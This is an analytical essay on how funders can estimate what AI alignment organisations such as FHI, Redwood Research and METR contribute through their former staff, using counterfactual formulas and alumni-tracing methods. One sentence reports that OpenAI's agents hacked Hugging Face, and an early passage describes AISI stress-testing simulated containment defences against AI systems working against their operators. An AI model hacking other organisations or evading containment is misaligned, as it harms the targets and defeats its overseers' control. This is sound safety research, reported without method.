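# Crediting a research organisation for the later work of its former staff

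## How a research organisation's former staff carry its value elsewhere

Besides publishing findings, research organisations employ people who learn how to do research and then take that knowledge to other jobs. When these organisations seek philanthropic or public money, they often count the later work of former staff as part of their own value. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Redwood Research in Berkeley have both made such claims. A claim like this may be correct, or the organisation may have done little more than hire well. To judge it, a funder has to estimate how much of an alumnus's later work the organisation caused. An alumnus here is anyone who worked at the organisation for a stated minimum time and has left, whatever they did next.

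Many of the cases come from applied alignment labs, which run experiments to test ways of making AI systems safe. Their researchers train an existing model differently or build a safeguard around it, then measure how often they can make it misbehave. Geoffrey Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's research body for AI risks. When AISI began studying how to contain AI systems that might work against their operators, no developer had containment defences in place, so AISI's researchers simulated them and then attacked the simulated defences.

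### Why staff move, and where they go

No single kind of employer offers everything this research needs. AI companies have the most capable models, and Irving thinks some work goes most smoothly inside them, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the internals of the newest systems. Government institutes sit close to decisions: within days of arriving at AISI, Irving was helping with the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges by AI developers. Universities draw some people too. Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, interviewed Stephen Casper, who recently held a research residency at AISI and is now taking up a tenure-track post in public policy at Harvard. (Casper told Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems, so a person's later work need not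 point the way a former host would choose.)

New non-profits offer researchers independence. The researchers from AISI and the alignment group Timaeus who founded Resolution in 2026 considered joining an AI company but decided against it. If they found only evidence that alignment is hard, they wanted to be free to say so loudly, and they thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. Other departures follow a disagreement. According to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after objecting to the company's defence agreements. Some departures have little to do with the work. Irving left AISI, which he calls his favourite job to date, for family reasons.

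Demand is also strong for people already trained elsewhere. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard repeatedly that senior researchers with time to supervise are scarce. Organisations short of supervisors look for recruits who need little supervision.

A single career can pass through several kinds of employer. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes Paul Christiano's. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and he now leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Both former employers could claim some credit for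 what he does there, but if each claimed all of it, his work would be counted twice.

### Five channels from a past job to later work

A research organisation can affect its former staff's later work through the skills, contacts, ideas and research agendas they take with them, the credential that helps them get hired, and the new organisations that former colleagues start together.

Most people think of this value as skills. The people MATS Research interviewed wanted researchers who can work in a large production codebase and, above all, who have research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions, scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance. Resolution's founders describe this sort of judgement as tacit knowledge gained through long experience and intensive mentorship, which a good research job provides. *Chris MacLeod*, a staff page of the AI safety non-profit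 FAR.AI, gives a more ordinary example. MacLeod worked on interviewing and assessment design at a company called Triplebyte, and later did technical recruiting for FAR.AI. The second job plainly draws on the first, but we can't tell from a CV whether he was already good at assessing engineers when he joined Triplebyte.

Contacts matter because hiring managers trust people they know. In the MATS Research interviews, having worked directly with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, counted for more than credentials, job interviews or publications. This finding is a synthesis of impressions, not a count of responses, and MATS Research has an interest in it because its fellowship supplies such endorsements. Still, it fits the origin of Resolution, whose founders name the earlier collaboration between AISI's alignment team and Timaeus as one of the main reasons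 for joining forces.

A credential, unlike a contact, can help someone with people they have never met. Resolution's launch announcement describes Irving as "ex-DeepMind, OpenAI, and Google Brain" and presents the scientific reputation of its senior staff as a reason for leading theorists to join. Irving's record supports the credential, since he mentions in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. But a famous employer's name can also help someone win a job without making them any better at it. In that case another applicant loses what the alumnus gains, and the field as a whole may be no better off.

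Former staff can take research ideas to their next employers. Debate, for example, is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them, in the hope that the judge will spot a false argument more easily when an opponent challenges it. Irving co-wrote a theoretical paper on debate that appeared in 2023, the year he left DeepMind. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), published while he was at AISI, cites that paper along with the institute's own research agenda. Resolution now plans to pursue debate as one of its research areas. Work on debate has continued through Irving's two changes of employer, but other people worked on it as well, and it might have reached the British government without him.

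Former staff carry value elsewhere most visibly by founding new organisations. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported Resolution's launch in June 2026 under its first name, Sequent. By August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, it had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving, merged with Timaeus and hired close to 30 people. At Sampura Research, a smaller organisation, former Google colleagues Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob are building a system in which people and AI models jointly judge the behaviour of other models. NDTV Profit reported that they had $6.5 million in funds, with another $4.2 million pledged.

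An employer that produces capable founders may help relieve a shortage in the field. Resolution's founders regard the lack of experienced researchers for founding teams as one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money. They also concede that they may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people, and that they do not plan to develop researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Much of Resolution's initial capacity already existed at AISI and Timaeus, so it would be wrong to count all thirty posts as new capacity.

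These channels overlap, and a single job can involve all of them. They are useful as a checklist of places to look for an effect, but valuing each one separately and adding up the results would overstate the total.

### General skills, firm-specific skills and who pays for them

Whether an employer gains from training someone depends on where else the skill is useful. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, called training general when it is useful to many employers besides the one that provides it. For example, a doctor who interns at one hospital can practise at another. Training is specific when it raises productivity more at the firm that provides it than elsewhere. The usual example is familiarity with how one organisation runs, which loses most of its value when the person leaves.

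An alignment lab teaches general skills, such as designing an experiment that could show a safeguard to be useless, and skills that are mostly specific to the lab, such as knowing its code and whom to ask when the computing cluster breaks. Specific skills can matter a lot. MATS Research found that AI companies fill jobs putting safety methods into production largely with their existing engineers, who already understand their company's systems.

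Becker's account of who pays for training rests on a simple equation. Let MP be what a worker could produce during the training period if nobody spent any time on training, W the wage in that period, and C the full cost of the training, including lost output. Let G be the employer's later return, which is the yearly gap between what the worker produces and what the worker earns, added up over later years and discounted to the present. In a competitive labour market,

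MP + G = W + C.

If the training is perfectly general, other employers will bid up the worker's later wage by the full rise in productivity. The employer that provided it gets nothing back (G = 0), so it will offer the training only if the trainee bears the cost by accepting a lower wage in the meantime (W = MP − C). Rivals have no reason to pay extra for specific training, so the employer can keep some of the gain. But it loses its investment if the worker quits, and Becker expected the two sides to share both the cost and the return.

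His example of an employer that breaks these rules is the military, which paid at least part of the cost of general training but then did not match civilian wages. The more useful a skill was in civilian life, the less likely its holder was to re-enlist. Well over 90 per cent of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. This was a heavy staffing loss for the military, but anyone concerned with the country's supply of pilots would have considered it one of the most useful things the armed forces did.

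A non-profit lab that trains researchers and then loses them to richer employers cannot bill those employers. Nor can it direct where the researchers' skills go, because nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it. But a funder that wants safer AI and does not mind whose name is on the work benefits wherever the former staff do something useful. If that funder counted only the work done at the lab, it would undervalue the lab and perhaps support too little training.

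A researcher who accepts a lower salary at the lab than a company would have paid has paid part of the cost of their training, and might have learned the same things without the funder's help. But Becker's prediction that employers never pay for general training fails in many places. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) examines German apprenticeships, which are largely general, follow a set curriculum and end in an outside examination. A 1991 study put the gross cost of an apprentice at about DM 29,600 a year and the value of the apprentice's output at about DM 11,700, a net cost to the employer of about DM 17,900. Even under assumptions that Acemoglu and Pischke chose to keep the estimate low, firms with 500 or more employees had a net cost of about DM 7,500 per apprentice.

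When labour markets are not perfectly competitive, training can raise a worker's output by more than it raises the wage, and the employer keeps part of the benefit for as long as the worker stays. A lab may therefore recover some of its training costs through better research before anyone leaves. That benefit should be counted in the lab's own output, not in the value of its alumni.

### What the organisation caused

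Acemoglu and Pischke also report that most studies do not find the lower earnings during general training that Becker's theory implies. His defenders reply that employers may have chosen abler workers for training, who would have earned more anyway. Similarly, a lab with a list of successful alumni may have hired people who would have succeeded anyway.

Ines, an invented researcher, joins an alignment lab after a doctorate in physics. After two years she moves to a government institute, where she completes six sound evaluations of AI models in three years. A typical newcomer to the institute completes three in the same time. The lab's director tells a funder that the lab deserves credit for the three extra evaluations.

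Testing that claim requires a counterfactual: what would have happened if the organisation had not employed the person, or had not existed. Suppose that without the lab Ines would have spent those two years at a software company, joined the institute anyway and completed four evaluations in the same three years. The training effect is the change in her later work caused by her time at the lab, which is six minus four, or two evaluations. The third evaluation in the director's claim arises because Ines would have done better than average anyway, and the lab was good at spotting that. This is the selection effect, the part of alumni success that reflects whom the organisation hired rather than what it did for them.

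The training effect includes changes to a person's career as well as what they learnt. If Ines had been heading for a career in finance until a colleague at the lab recommended her to the institute, all six evaluations would count towards the effect, even if she had learnt nothing at the lab. The effect can also be negative, for example if she had spent two years on a method that nobody else uses and fallen behind her contemporaries.

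The wording of the counterfactual also matters. If the lab had merely turned Ines down, she might have found a similar post nearby. If the lab had never existed, that other post might have had far more applicants, or the people who created it might never have met. In either case, only the six evaluations can be observed, while the figure of four is a judgement about events that did not happen. Most of the work in an honest estimate is defending that judgement.

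### Who uses these estimates

Funders have to decide whether a lab with a modest publication record deserves support for the people who leave it for work elsewhere, and whether the same money would do more in a fellowship or a university. Directors have to decide how many junior researchers to take on and how much senior staff time to spend on mentoring, which the MATS Research interviews suggest is the scarcest resource in the field. Resolution, for example, chose to hire experienced people and leave early-career development to others, and its founders openly worry about the effect on younger researchers.

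Prospective staff want to know what a job will do for them. When MATS Research published its findings, one reader asked where junior people could go to build career capital, the skills and standing that make later work possible. A list of impressive alumni is a poor answer, because the organisation may mainly be good at choosing people who would have succeeded anywhere. In that case, a newcomer would gain little by joining.

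## Turn the claim into a quantity that can be estimated

Organisations rarely put a number on the value of their former staff. They name a few well-known people, or point to new organisations that alumni have started. Before a funder can check such a claim, it has to work out which people and years the claim covers, and what to compare those people's work with. The histories of the Future of Humanity Institute, Redwood Research and METR show how much of this a funder has to fill in.

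### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including the risks of advanced AI. It started with three years' funding and ran for nearly nineteen years, until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. In a statement on its website after the closure, FHI claimed to have inspired "a vibrant ecosystem of organizations" and said its alumni would go on researching the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere.

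Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's earliest researchers, gives a longer account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He writes that the people who left in FHI's last years built an "impressive alumni network" and several new non-profits. He also describes earlier departures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped create the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The programme grew into FHI's largest team, then left the university in 2021 to escape the Philosophy Faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

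In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the journalist Ough goes further and credits FHI with producing "a generation of researchers and leaders" who now work in AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. (The magazine that published his article discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was FHI's biggest donor.) One of his examples is Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, then helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback and later headed alignment at OpenAI. Paul Christiano helped invent the same method while at OpenAI, so FHI is at most one of several organisations that could claim credit for it.

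A funder can't learn from these statements what would have happened without FHI. Dafoe joined to set up the governance programme, and might have set up something similar at another university. Ó hÉigeartaigh may have been a capable organiser before he arrived. Words like "inspired" and "produced" imply that FHI caused the later work, but the evidence for this is mostly that FHI came first.

In his farewell to FHI, where he worked, Sandberg concedes that his list of research topics may look like claiming credit, and that for many of them FHI was not the only early actor. Associates outside the institute often did most of the field-building. He also writes that many of the organisations FHI seeded are unlike it or "have different goals". They may still do valuable work, but a funder that supported FHI for its original goals has to decide how much of that work it wanted to fund.

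It is also unclear who belongs to the alumni network. FHI gave people short contracts, usually for two or three years, because Oxford made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone. This let it take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg guesses that it offered extensions to about 30 per cent of its hires. At that rate, about 70 of every 100 hires would have left without an offer to stay. A funder would learn almost nothing about the other alumni from a list of ten distinguished ones.

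From 2020 people left for a different reason. The faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and FHI lost lead researchers and many of its junior staff, whom it would presumably have liked to keep. A single average for all FHI's alumni would therefore mix people it had chosen not to keep with people it could not hold on to. (Departures that an outside decision forces can also help to separate an organisation's influence from its choice of staff.)

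### Redwood Research and METR

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, began work on AI alignment in 2021. In its first year, its staff said that some of Redwood's value would come from building research capacity, including for other organisations that might poach its employees. The claim doesn't specify how many people this would involve, or whether the other organisations could have hired someone equally good.

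Public evidence about where Redwood's former staff went is patchy. Around ten people had left the organisation by early 2023, some through layoffs. Its research team had never had more than about fifteen members, not counting interns. One researcher who later moved from Redwood to the AI company Anthropic judged, after a year there, that their output had been relatively low, mainly because they had not found projects with good enough core ideas. They intended to collaborate more closely with their former Redwood colleagues. A job at a leading AI company is therefore not enough to show that an alumnus is doing valuable work. This researcher might even have done more by staying at Redwood.

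Most of the argument about Redwood's field-building concerns the training programmes it ran alongside its research. These included two rounds of a machine-learning bootcamp and a shorter research programme that temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people. In 2023, anonymous critics argued that many projects in the shorter programme had too little mentoring, and that Redwood did not intend to pursue that line of research for much longer. They also alleged that burnout was common among Redwood's staff, and argued that the whole field is harmed when a researcher burns out. If they were right, some of Redwood's effect on later work was negative. Redwood's chief executive replied that he shared many of their concerns but disagreed with important parts of the critique.

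One of Redwood's defenders worked on the team that later became METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. She said Redwood's programmes were her team's biggest single source of hires, having produced three employees and two people on work trials. She also called the bootcamp the best teaching she had ever had, though she acknowledged that she was socially close to Redwood. The count of five is better evidence than her praise because other people could check it. But it is a gross figure, and we don't know whom the team would have hired instead. Taking a bootcamp also doesn't make someone a former employee. Redwood can reasonably claim credit for its courses, but it should keep that claim separate from any claim about its former staff.

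Sometimes a whole team leaves together, as when METR separated in 2023 from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded. The separation changed the team's employer much more than its work, yet every founding member of METR would look like a success on a list of ARC's former staff. If ARC deserves credit, it is mostly for what it did before the team left, such as giving it a legal home and helping it become established.

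A list of leavers would also miss people METR hired later who had never worked at ARC. Some of them might not have those jobs if ARC had not hosted the original team. When a team leaves together, it therefore makes more sense to ask what the team would have done without its host than to count its members. Could its founders have started independently or found another host? The same question applies to the Centre for the Governance of AI.

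ARC and Redwood both helped the team get started. The team used an office that Redwood ran, and Redwood and METR still work together. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a joint report from August 2026 in which two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If either METR investigator once worked at ARC, then ARC, METR and Redwood could all count the same report.

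### A formula for the marginal contribution

To turn any of these claims into something a funder can estimate, we need to subtract what would have happened anyway:

marginal contribution = gross later work − what the same people would have done anyway − work displaced

or, in symbols, M = G − A − D. All the terms have to cover the same years and use the same unit, such as completed evaluations or researcher-years.

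The formula follows from comparing two histories, one with the lab and one without it. In the history with the lab, its alumni do G and everyone else does E₁. Without the lab, the same people do A and everyone else does E₀. The difference between the two totals is

(G + E₁) − (A + E₀) = G − A − (E₀ − E₁).

The last bracket is D, the net amount of work that other people no longer do because of the alumni. It is usually positive, since alumni take jobs that others wanted. It can be negative if alumni make other people more productive, for example by starting an organisation that employs researchers who would otherwise have left the field.

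Ines completed six evaluations at the government institute, where a typical newcomer completes three. Her record is the same in every row below, and only the assumed outcome without the lab changes.

| Without the lab | G | A | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines joins the institute anyway and completes four evaluations | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Ines goes into finance and the institute leaves the post empty | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
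| Ines goes into finance and a newcomer, who otherwise leaves the field, takes the post | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ines goes into finance and a newcomer, who otherwise completes one evaluation elsewhere, takes the post | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The lab's contribution ranges from two evaluations to six, depending on events that nobody can observe. In the last row, for example, the newcomer would have completed three evaluations at the institute but completes only one in another job, so the field loses two.

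If Ines would have joined the institute anyway, she would have held the same post with or without the lab and displaced nobody. Subtracting both her own four evaluations and the typical newcomer's three would then subtract too much, giving 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 and wrongly implying that the lab had done harm. The newcomer belongs in the calculation only if they would have had the job without the lab. Estimating how often that happens requires evidence about the labour market as well as the alumni.

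The formula also leaves out what Ines produced during her two years at the lab, because that is part of the lab's own output. If she would otherwise have spent those years doing good safety research elsewhere, the value of that lost research should be subtracted from the lab's output. A funder needs to estimate both the lab's own output and its effect on the later work of former staff, but should count each item only once.

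### Four comparisons that are easy to confuse

People who disagree about the value of a lab's alumni are often comparing them with different things. The lab's director compared Ines with a typical newcomer to the institute. A sceptic might compare her with how she would have turned out had she never worked at the lab. Both comparisons can be correct, but they are answers to different questions.

**The person without the lab.** This comparison gives the training effect (two evaluations for Ines), which somebody considering a job at the lab would want to know. For Leike, we would need to know what research he would have done if he had never spent time at FHI. We can't learn that from his later positions at OpenAI and Anthropic, because we see only the career he had after spending time there.

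The comparison is with what the person *would* have done, which may be less valuable than the best they *could* have done. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argues that many of the additional people whom Redwood, METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI hire could achieve more by founding, or joining early, organisations that build up the field's capacity. If that is right, some people have a reason to turn down research jobs, although a good researcher may be poor at running a training programme. But if Ines would have gone to a software company, the value of a training programme she might have founded does not belong in A.

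**Someone else in the later job.** The director's comparison with a typical newcomer measures how much the institute gained by choosing Ines, and would be just as valid if she had never been at the lab. For the team that became METR, the useful comparison would be between its five recruits from Redwood's programmes and the next five people it would have considered. The lab gets credit for this difference only if its training or recommendation is the reason the better candidate was available to hire.

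Suppose that if Ines had declined the job, the lab would have hired Tomas. Ines would complete six evaluations in later life with the lab's training and four without it. Tomas would complete five with it and one without it. If the lab hires Ines, they complete seven in total (six from her and one from him). If it hires Tomas, they complete nine (five from him and four from her). Leaving displacement aside, Tomas is the better choice, although Ines would look more impressive on a list of alumni. A lab that wants to help the field should therefore look for people who will improve most with its training, even if hiring people who need it least would produce a more famous alumni list.

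This comparison also depends on whether the lab can hire a replacement. During FHI's hiring freeze, when a researcher left, the position often stayed empty. Ough reports that the freeze was sometimes relaxed by negotiation, so some replacements were possible, but it still made each departure a greater loss than it would have been a few years earlier.

**Other uses of the lab's money and mentors' time.** A lab can improve its staff and still be a poor way to train researchers if the same resources would have trained more of them elsewhere. By early 2023 Redwood had received about $21 million, around a third of it for an office shared with other organisations. One of several alternatives its critics proposed was to give twenty early-career researchers about $100,000 each for a year, with a mentor's call about once a month, and then back those who did well. That would have cost about $2 million.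 Nobody ran the programme, so we can't say whether the researchers would have learnt as much from a monthly call as from working beside experienced colleagues.

One of Redwood's defenders objected that the money would not have gone to these alternatives, because he thought Redwood's main funder had plenty of money at the time but too few people to assess grants. Another researcher pointed out that Redwood had also used some of the grantmakers' time. A grantmaker at the funder then admitted that she had been slower than she could have been to contact several academics he had recommended, partly because she was busy with other applications. The exchange shows that a budget in dollars can leave out the resource that is scarce, though it doesn't settle whether Redwood was worth its cost.

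FHI had a similar problem. Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million in 2018, and Sandberg writes that a large part remained unspent, because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later imposed its freezes. To add a researcher, FHI needed permission to hire and hours of administration, both harder to get than money. Experienced mentors are scarce too, so a funder should also ask what a lab's mentors would have done with the hours they spent on junior staff, including how much research they would have finished themselves.

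### What the lab loses when people leave

Sandberg praises FHI's alumni network but adds in the same sentence that the departures "severely reduced the Institute". Claims of credit for alumni work usually leave out this loss, which includes the work the person would have done by staying, the time the post stands empty, and the hours colleagues spend finding and training a replacement.

We can see some of it in FHI's administration. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs there, sometimes worked 22-hour days. By the time she left in June 2022, the staff had shrunk to its size when she arrived in 2017. According to Ough, the faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. A count of alumni research would leave out this loss because Singh was not a researcher, although researchers depended on her work.

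The value of training somebody is separate from the value of their leaving. Imagine Ines could have stayed at the lab for the three years she spent at the institute, and done work there worth five evaluations. Her replacement does work worth three, and colleagues lose the equivalent of one while they train the replacement. The lab is worse off by three (5 − 3 + 1). The institute is better off by three, because it gets Ines's six evaluations instead of a newcomer's three. Her move has added nothing to the field overall, before we count what the replacement and the newcomer would have done in other jobs. The lab still deserves credit for making her a better researcher, but not extra credit for letting her go.

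When a whole team leaves, the field can lose much less than the former host does. FHI lost its largest team in 2021, but the team carried on as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Staying at FHI might also have meant doing less. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project there, wanted to extend it worldwide and had an offer of philanthropic money. Ough reports that accepting the grant was too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers, and that the expansion never happened. For people who left FHI after 2020, the alternative was therefore to stay at an institute more constrained than the one they had joined.

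Whether to subtract the output a lab loses when staff leave depends on what else is in the calculation. If a funder measures everything the lab actually produced and adds the marginal contribution of its alumni, the vacancies have already lowered the lab's measured output, so subtracting the loss would count it twice. But if a lab reports only its alumni's achievements, the funder should ask for the lab's own output over the same period and check whether the alumni's achievements grew because the lab was collapsing.

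### Match the quantity to the decision

A funder deciding whether to close a lab, a director deciding whether to fill a post, and somebody awarding a prize for past work each need a different figure.

| Decision | Quantity to estimate | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the organisation should exist | Its own output plus the marginal contribution of all its future alumni | The same people, money and mentors without the organisation |
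| Whether it should hire one more person | The change in that total from adding one post | The next-best use of the salary and supervision |
| Whether to reward past work | The contribution it actually made, less other claimants' shares | What its alumni would have done without it |

When a funder is deciding whether to close an organisation, the work of past alumni matters only as evidence about future ones. Closing FHI ended its training of new people and whatever the remaining staff could do better together than apart, but former staff kept what they had learnt, and many still work on the same problems. The funder should therefore ask whether the next group of staff would gain as much as earlier groups did. An institute that trained people well when few others worked on its subject may add less once AI companies and government agencies train them too.

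A lab's staff might also have been quite productive without it. After finishing an influential paper, Redwood's leaders seriously considered closing the organisation and going to work at AI companies, where they would probably have continued some of their safety research. Crediting Redwood's existence with everything they have done since assumes that they would otherwise have done nothing.

Adding up individual contributions may not give the contribution of the whole organisation. Suppose two researchers meet at a lab and later start a project that neither would have started alone, and the project completes ten evaluations. If either researcher had been absent, none of the ten would have been completed, so each appears to have contributed ten. Adding these gives twenty, but together they contributed only ten. This double counting is most likely when staff leave to found something together,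 which is also when labs tend to make their largest claims.

Estimating the effect of one more hire requires a marginal figure, which can be much lower than the average. If a lab with ten researchers adds twenty evaluations to the field through their later work, its average is two per person. An eleventh researcher might raise the total only to twenty-one, because the same mentors would have less time for each person. FHI had about forty staff at its peak, and Sandberg thinks it failed to some extent to replace its informal early structure as it grew. Similarly, the critics complained that Redwood's shorter programme had brought in more junior people than it could mentor properly. If they were right, adding another participant could have made the programme worse for everyone already on it.

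A director should also count what the lab would lose when an extra hire leaves. If junior staff usually stay for two years and take a year to become useful, the lab gets about one useful year from each. Hiring them may still be right, but then most of the justification is their later work, and the director should say so when asking for the money.

A funder rewarding past work can judge it by what happened, including luck. In 2017, a funder might reasonably have expected little from a small AI governance programme in a philosophy faculty, but the programme became a successful independent centre, and a prize for results would reflect that. A decision about whether to fund a similar programme today should also consider the ones that failed. The funder would still have to divide the prize among FHI, Dafoe, the people who ran the centre after it left Oxford, and the donors who funded the centre.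 Since FHI has closed, the funder would also have to decide who, if anyone, should receive its share.

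## Build a record of everyone who left

Gross later work, the first term in the formula, is everything that alumni did after leaving. To estimate it, a funder needs to know who all the alumni are, including those who left research and those the organisation has lost touch with. AI labs can borrow most of the method from universities and law schools. The closest model is the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), a research institute with six sites in Europe. Lu, Velten and colleagues traced 2,284 people who completed a doctorate or a postdoctoral post there between 1997 and 2020 (*The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL*, 2023).

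### Decide who counts

An organisation should choose its minimum period of employment before anyone looks at what leavers went on to do. Otherwise it will be tempted to include a now-famous researcher who stayed for four months and ignore others who stayed just as long. EMBL's researchers counted postdocs who had spent at least a year there. A year is a reasonable default for a lab too, but it excludes people who left early because the job went badly, so the lab should also say how many of them there were. EMBL's record also leaves out doctoral students who didn't graduate, about one in twelve of those who started, given the programme's 92 per cent completion rate.

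Each person should appear only once. When an EMBL doctoral student stayed on as a postdoc, Lu and colleagues counted that person among the doctoral alumni and treated the postdoc as a later job. A lab needs a similar rule for interns who come back as employees. For most labs, something like this would work:

| Group | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Researchers employed for a year or more | Main count |
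| Operations staff employed for a year or more | Main count, with their own subtotal |
| Employees who left within a year | Separate list, with the same follow-up |
| Interns and visiting researchers | Separate list, unless the lab later employed them for a year |
| Contractors | Main count if the lab was their main employer for a year |
| People who only took a course or fellowship | Leave out, and assess the programme separately |

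The main count should include operations staff because some of them, like FHI's former administrator Ó hÉigeartaigh, go on to run organisations. They also need their own subtotal because nobody should expect them to publish papers. When a whole team leaves together, as METR's founders left ARC, the record should include every member but mark the departure as a single event.

### List the leavers before looking for them

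The list of names should come from payroll records, which include people their colleagues have forgotten. If those records are gone, or a funder can't see them, archived copies of the organisation's staff page are a rough substitute. They omit anyone who arrived and left between two copies, and perhaps contractors.

A list from a more convenient source can miss most former staff. *Tracking Career Outcomes for Postdoctoral Scholars* describes an attempt by the University of California, San Francisco, to follow its former postdocs. The researchers took the names from reports the university had to file for certain federal training grants. This gave them 1,431 postdocs, by their estimate only 33 per cent of those who left between 2000 and 2013. The groups that took part in these grants may have differed from the rest of the university, so tracing every name on the list would still not have shown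 what happened to the other two-thirds.

### Set the follow-up dates

A lab can't sensibly combine a record of one person's job a month after leaving with a record of another's after ten years. The American Bar Association (ABA) requires the US law schools it accredits to report what each graduate was doing on one fixed date. Under the ABA's *Employment Protocols For the Class of 2023* (2022), a graduate who has accepted a job but not started it by that date goes into a separate category, and an unpaid volunteer does not count as employed.

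Staff leave a lab throughout the year, so it makes more sense to check each person at fixed intervals after their last day, such as one, three and five years, than to check everyone on the same date. A single early check would miss people whose careers develop slowly. EMBL's doctoral alumni who became leaders of academic research groups did so an average of 6.1 years after their doctorates.

People who have not yet reached a follow-up date should be left out of the results for that date, not counted as failures. Lu and colleagues excluded 431 recent leavers from their five-year figures for this reason. They plan to update the record every four years and to follow each person for 24 years. A young lab will have less follow-up data, since few of its former staff, as at Redwood, can have been gone for five years.

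### Find out what they did next

Public career profiles are the best place to start, because a researcher can look up everyone on the list without waiting for a reply. Lu and colleagues found the current role of 89 per cent of EMBL's alumni through manual Google searches. *From goal to outcome*, a study of people with biomedical doctorates, did so for 95 per cent. Its team searched LinkedIn, university websites and publication databases, and two colleagues tried again when one person could not find somebody. Full career histories are harder to get, and Lu and colleagues could reconstruct them for only 71 per cent of alumni. A job title on a profile may also be out of date or flattering.

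A survey can collect information that no profile contains, such as unpublished work or the other jobs someone considered. But the people who reply may be doing better than those who don't. For example, the 123 people who chose to answer MATS's alumni survey in 2025 were mostly engaged or successful.

Publication records list dates and co-authors, so they are useful for checking a survey response or a CV. They are a poor way to find former staff, because someone who tests unreleased models for a government or builds safeguards inside a company may publish nothing. Common names also cause false matches.

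Administrative data don't depend on former staff answering a survey or keeping an online profile. The largest American example for research staff is UMETRICS, a record of the wages and suppliers that universities pay from research grants (Lane, Owen-Smith and colleagues, 2015, *New linked data on research investments*). According to the US National Science Foundation, the data cover 31 universities from 2001 to 2018, and the Census Bureau can link the employees to its own records. The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS), which runs the project, uses such data to show where former research employees live, which industries and companies hire them, and what they earn. IRIS's *From campus to career* (2025) follows people paid from grants between 2002 and 2024. Their most common destination was Michigan, with 28,565 people.

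Wage records also have gaps. The University of Texas System matched 70 to 84 per cent of its bachelor's and professional graduates to state wage records, but only 33 per cent of its PhDs, according to an article its staff wrote for the Association for Institutional Research (AIR, 2019). Its staff turned to national records, which cover over 96 per cent of American employment. Even those would miss an alignment researcher who moved from Berkeley to London, and they would show that somebody works for an AI company but not whether the job is in safety. UMETRICS leaves out most independent labs anyway, because it starts from university grants. Those labs can use it mainly as evidence about research training in general.

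### Code each job by written rules

Once the jobs are on the list, somebody has to sort them into categories, which is hard to do consistently. A group of American universities pooled data on their doctoral graduates' careers but could not compare the data, because each university had interpreted the same terms differently. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* describes the classification they helped to develop in response. It sorts people by employment sector, type of work and job function.

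*Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (Stayart, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could apply this classification consistently. Six university administrators separately coded the same 572 alumni records. All six agreed on the sector for 77 per cent of records, on the type of work for 55 per cent, and on the function for 36 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the definitions, added answers to common questions, and gave eight coders a new set of 219 records.

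They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement that would happen by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers treated 0.70 as the minimum acceptable score.

| What the coders classified | First round | After revising the rules |
|---|---|---|
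| Sector | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Type of work | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Function | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The better rules probably helped, but five of the eight coders had also taken part in the first round, and the records were different. The three newcomers did only slightly worse than the experienced coders. The study probably makes the task look easier than it would be for a lab, because the researchers had already removed alumni they could not locate or verify. Coding a record took about 1 minute 40 seconds, which excludes the time needed to find people, because each record came with a job title and usually a link to a profile.

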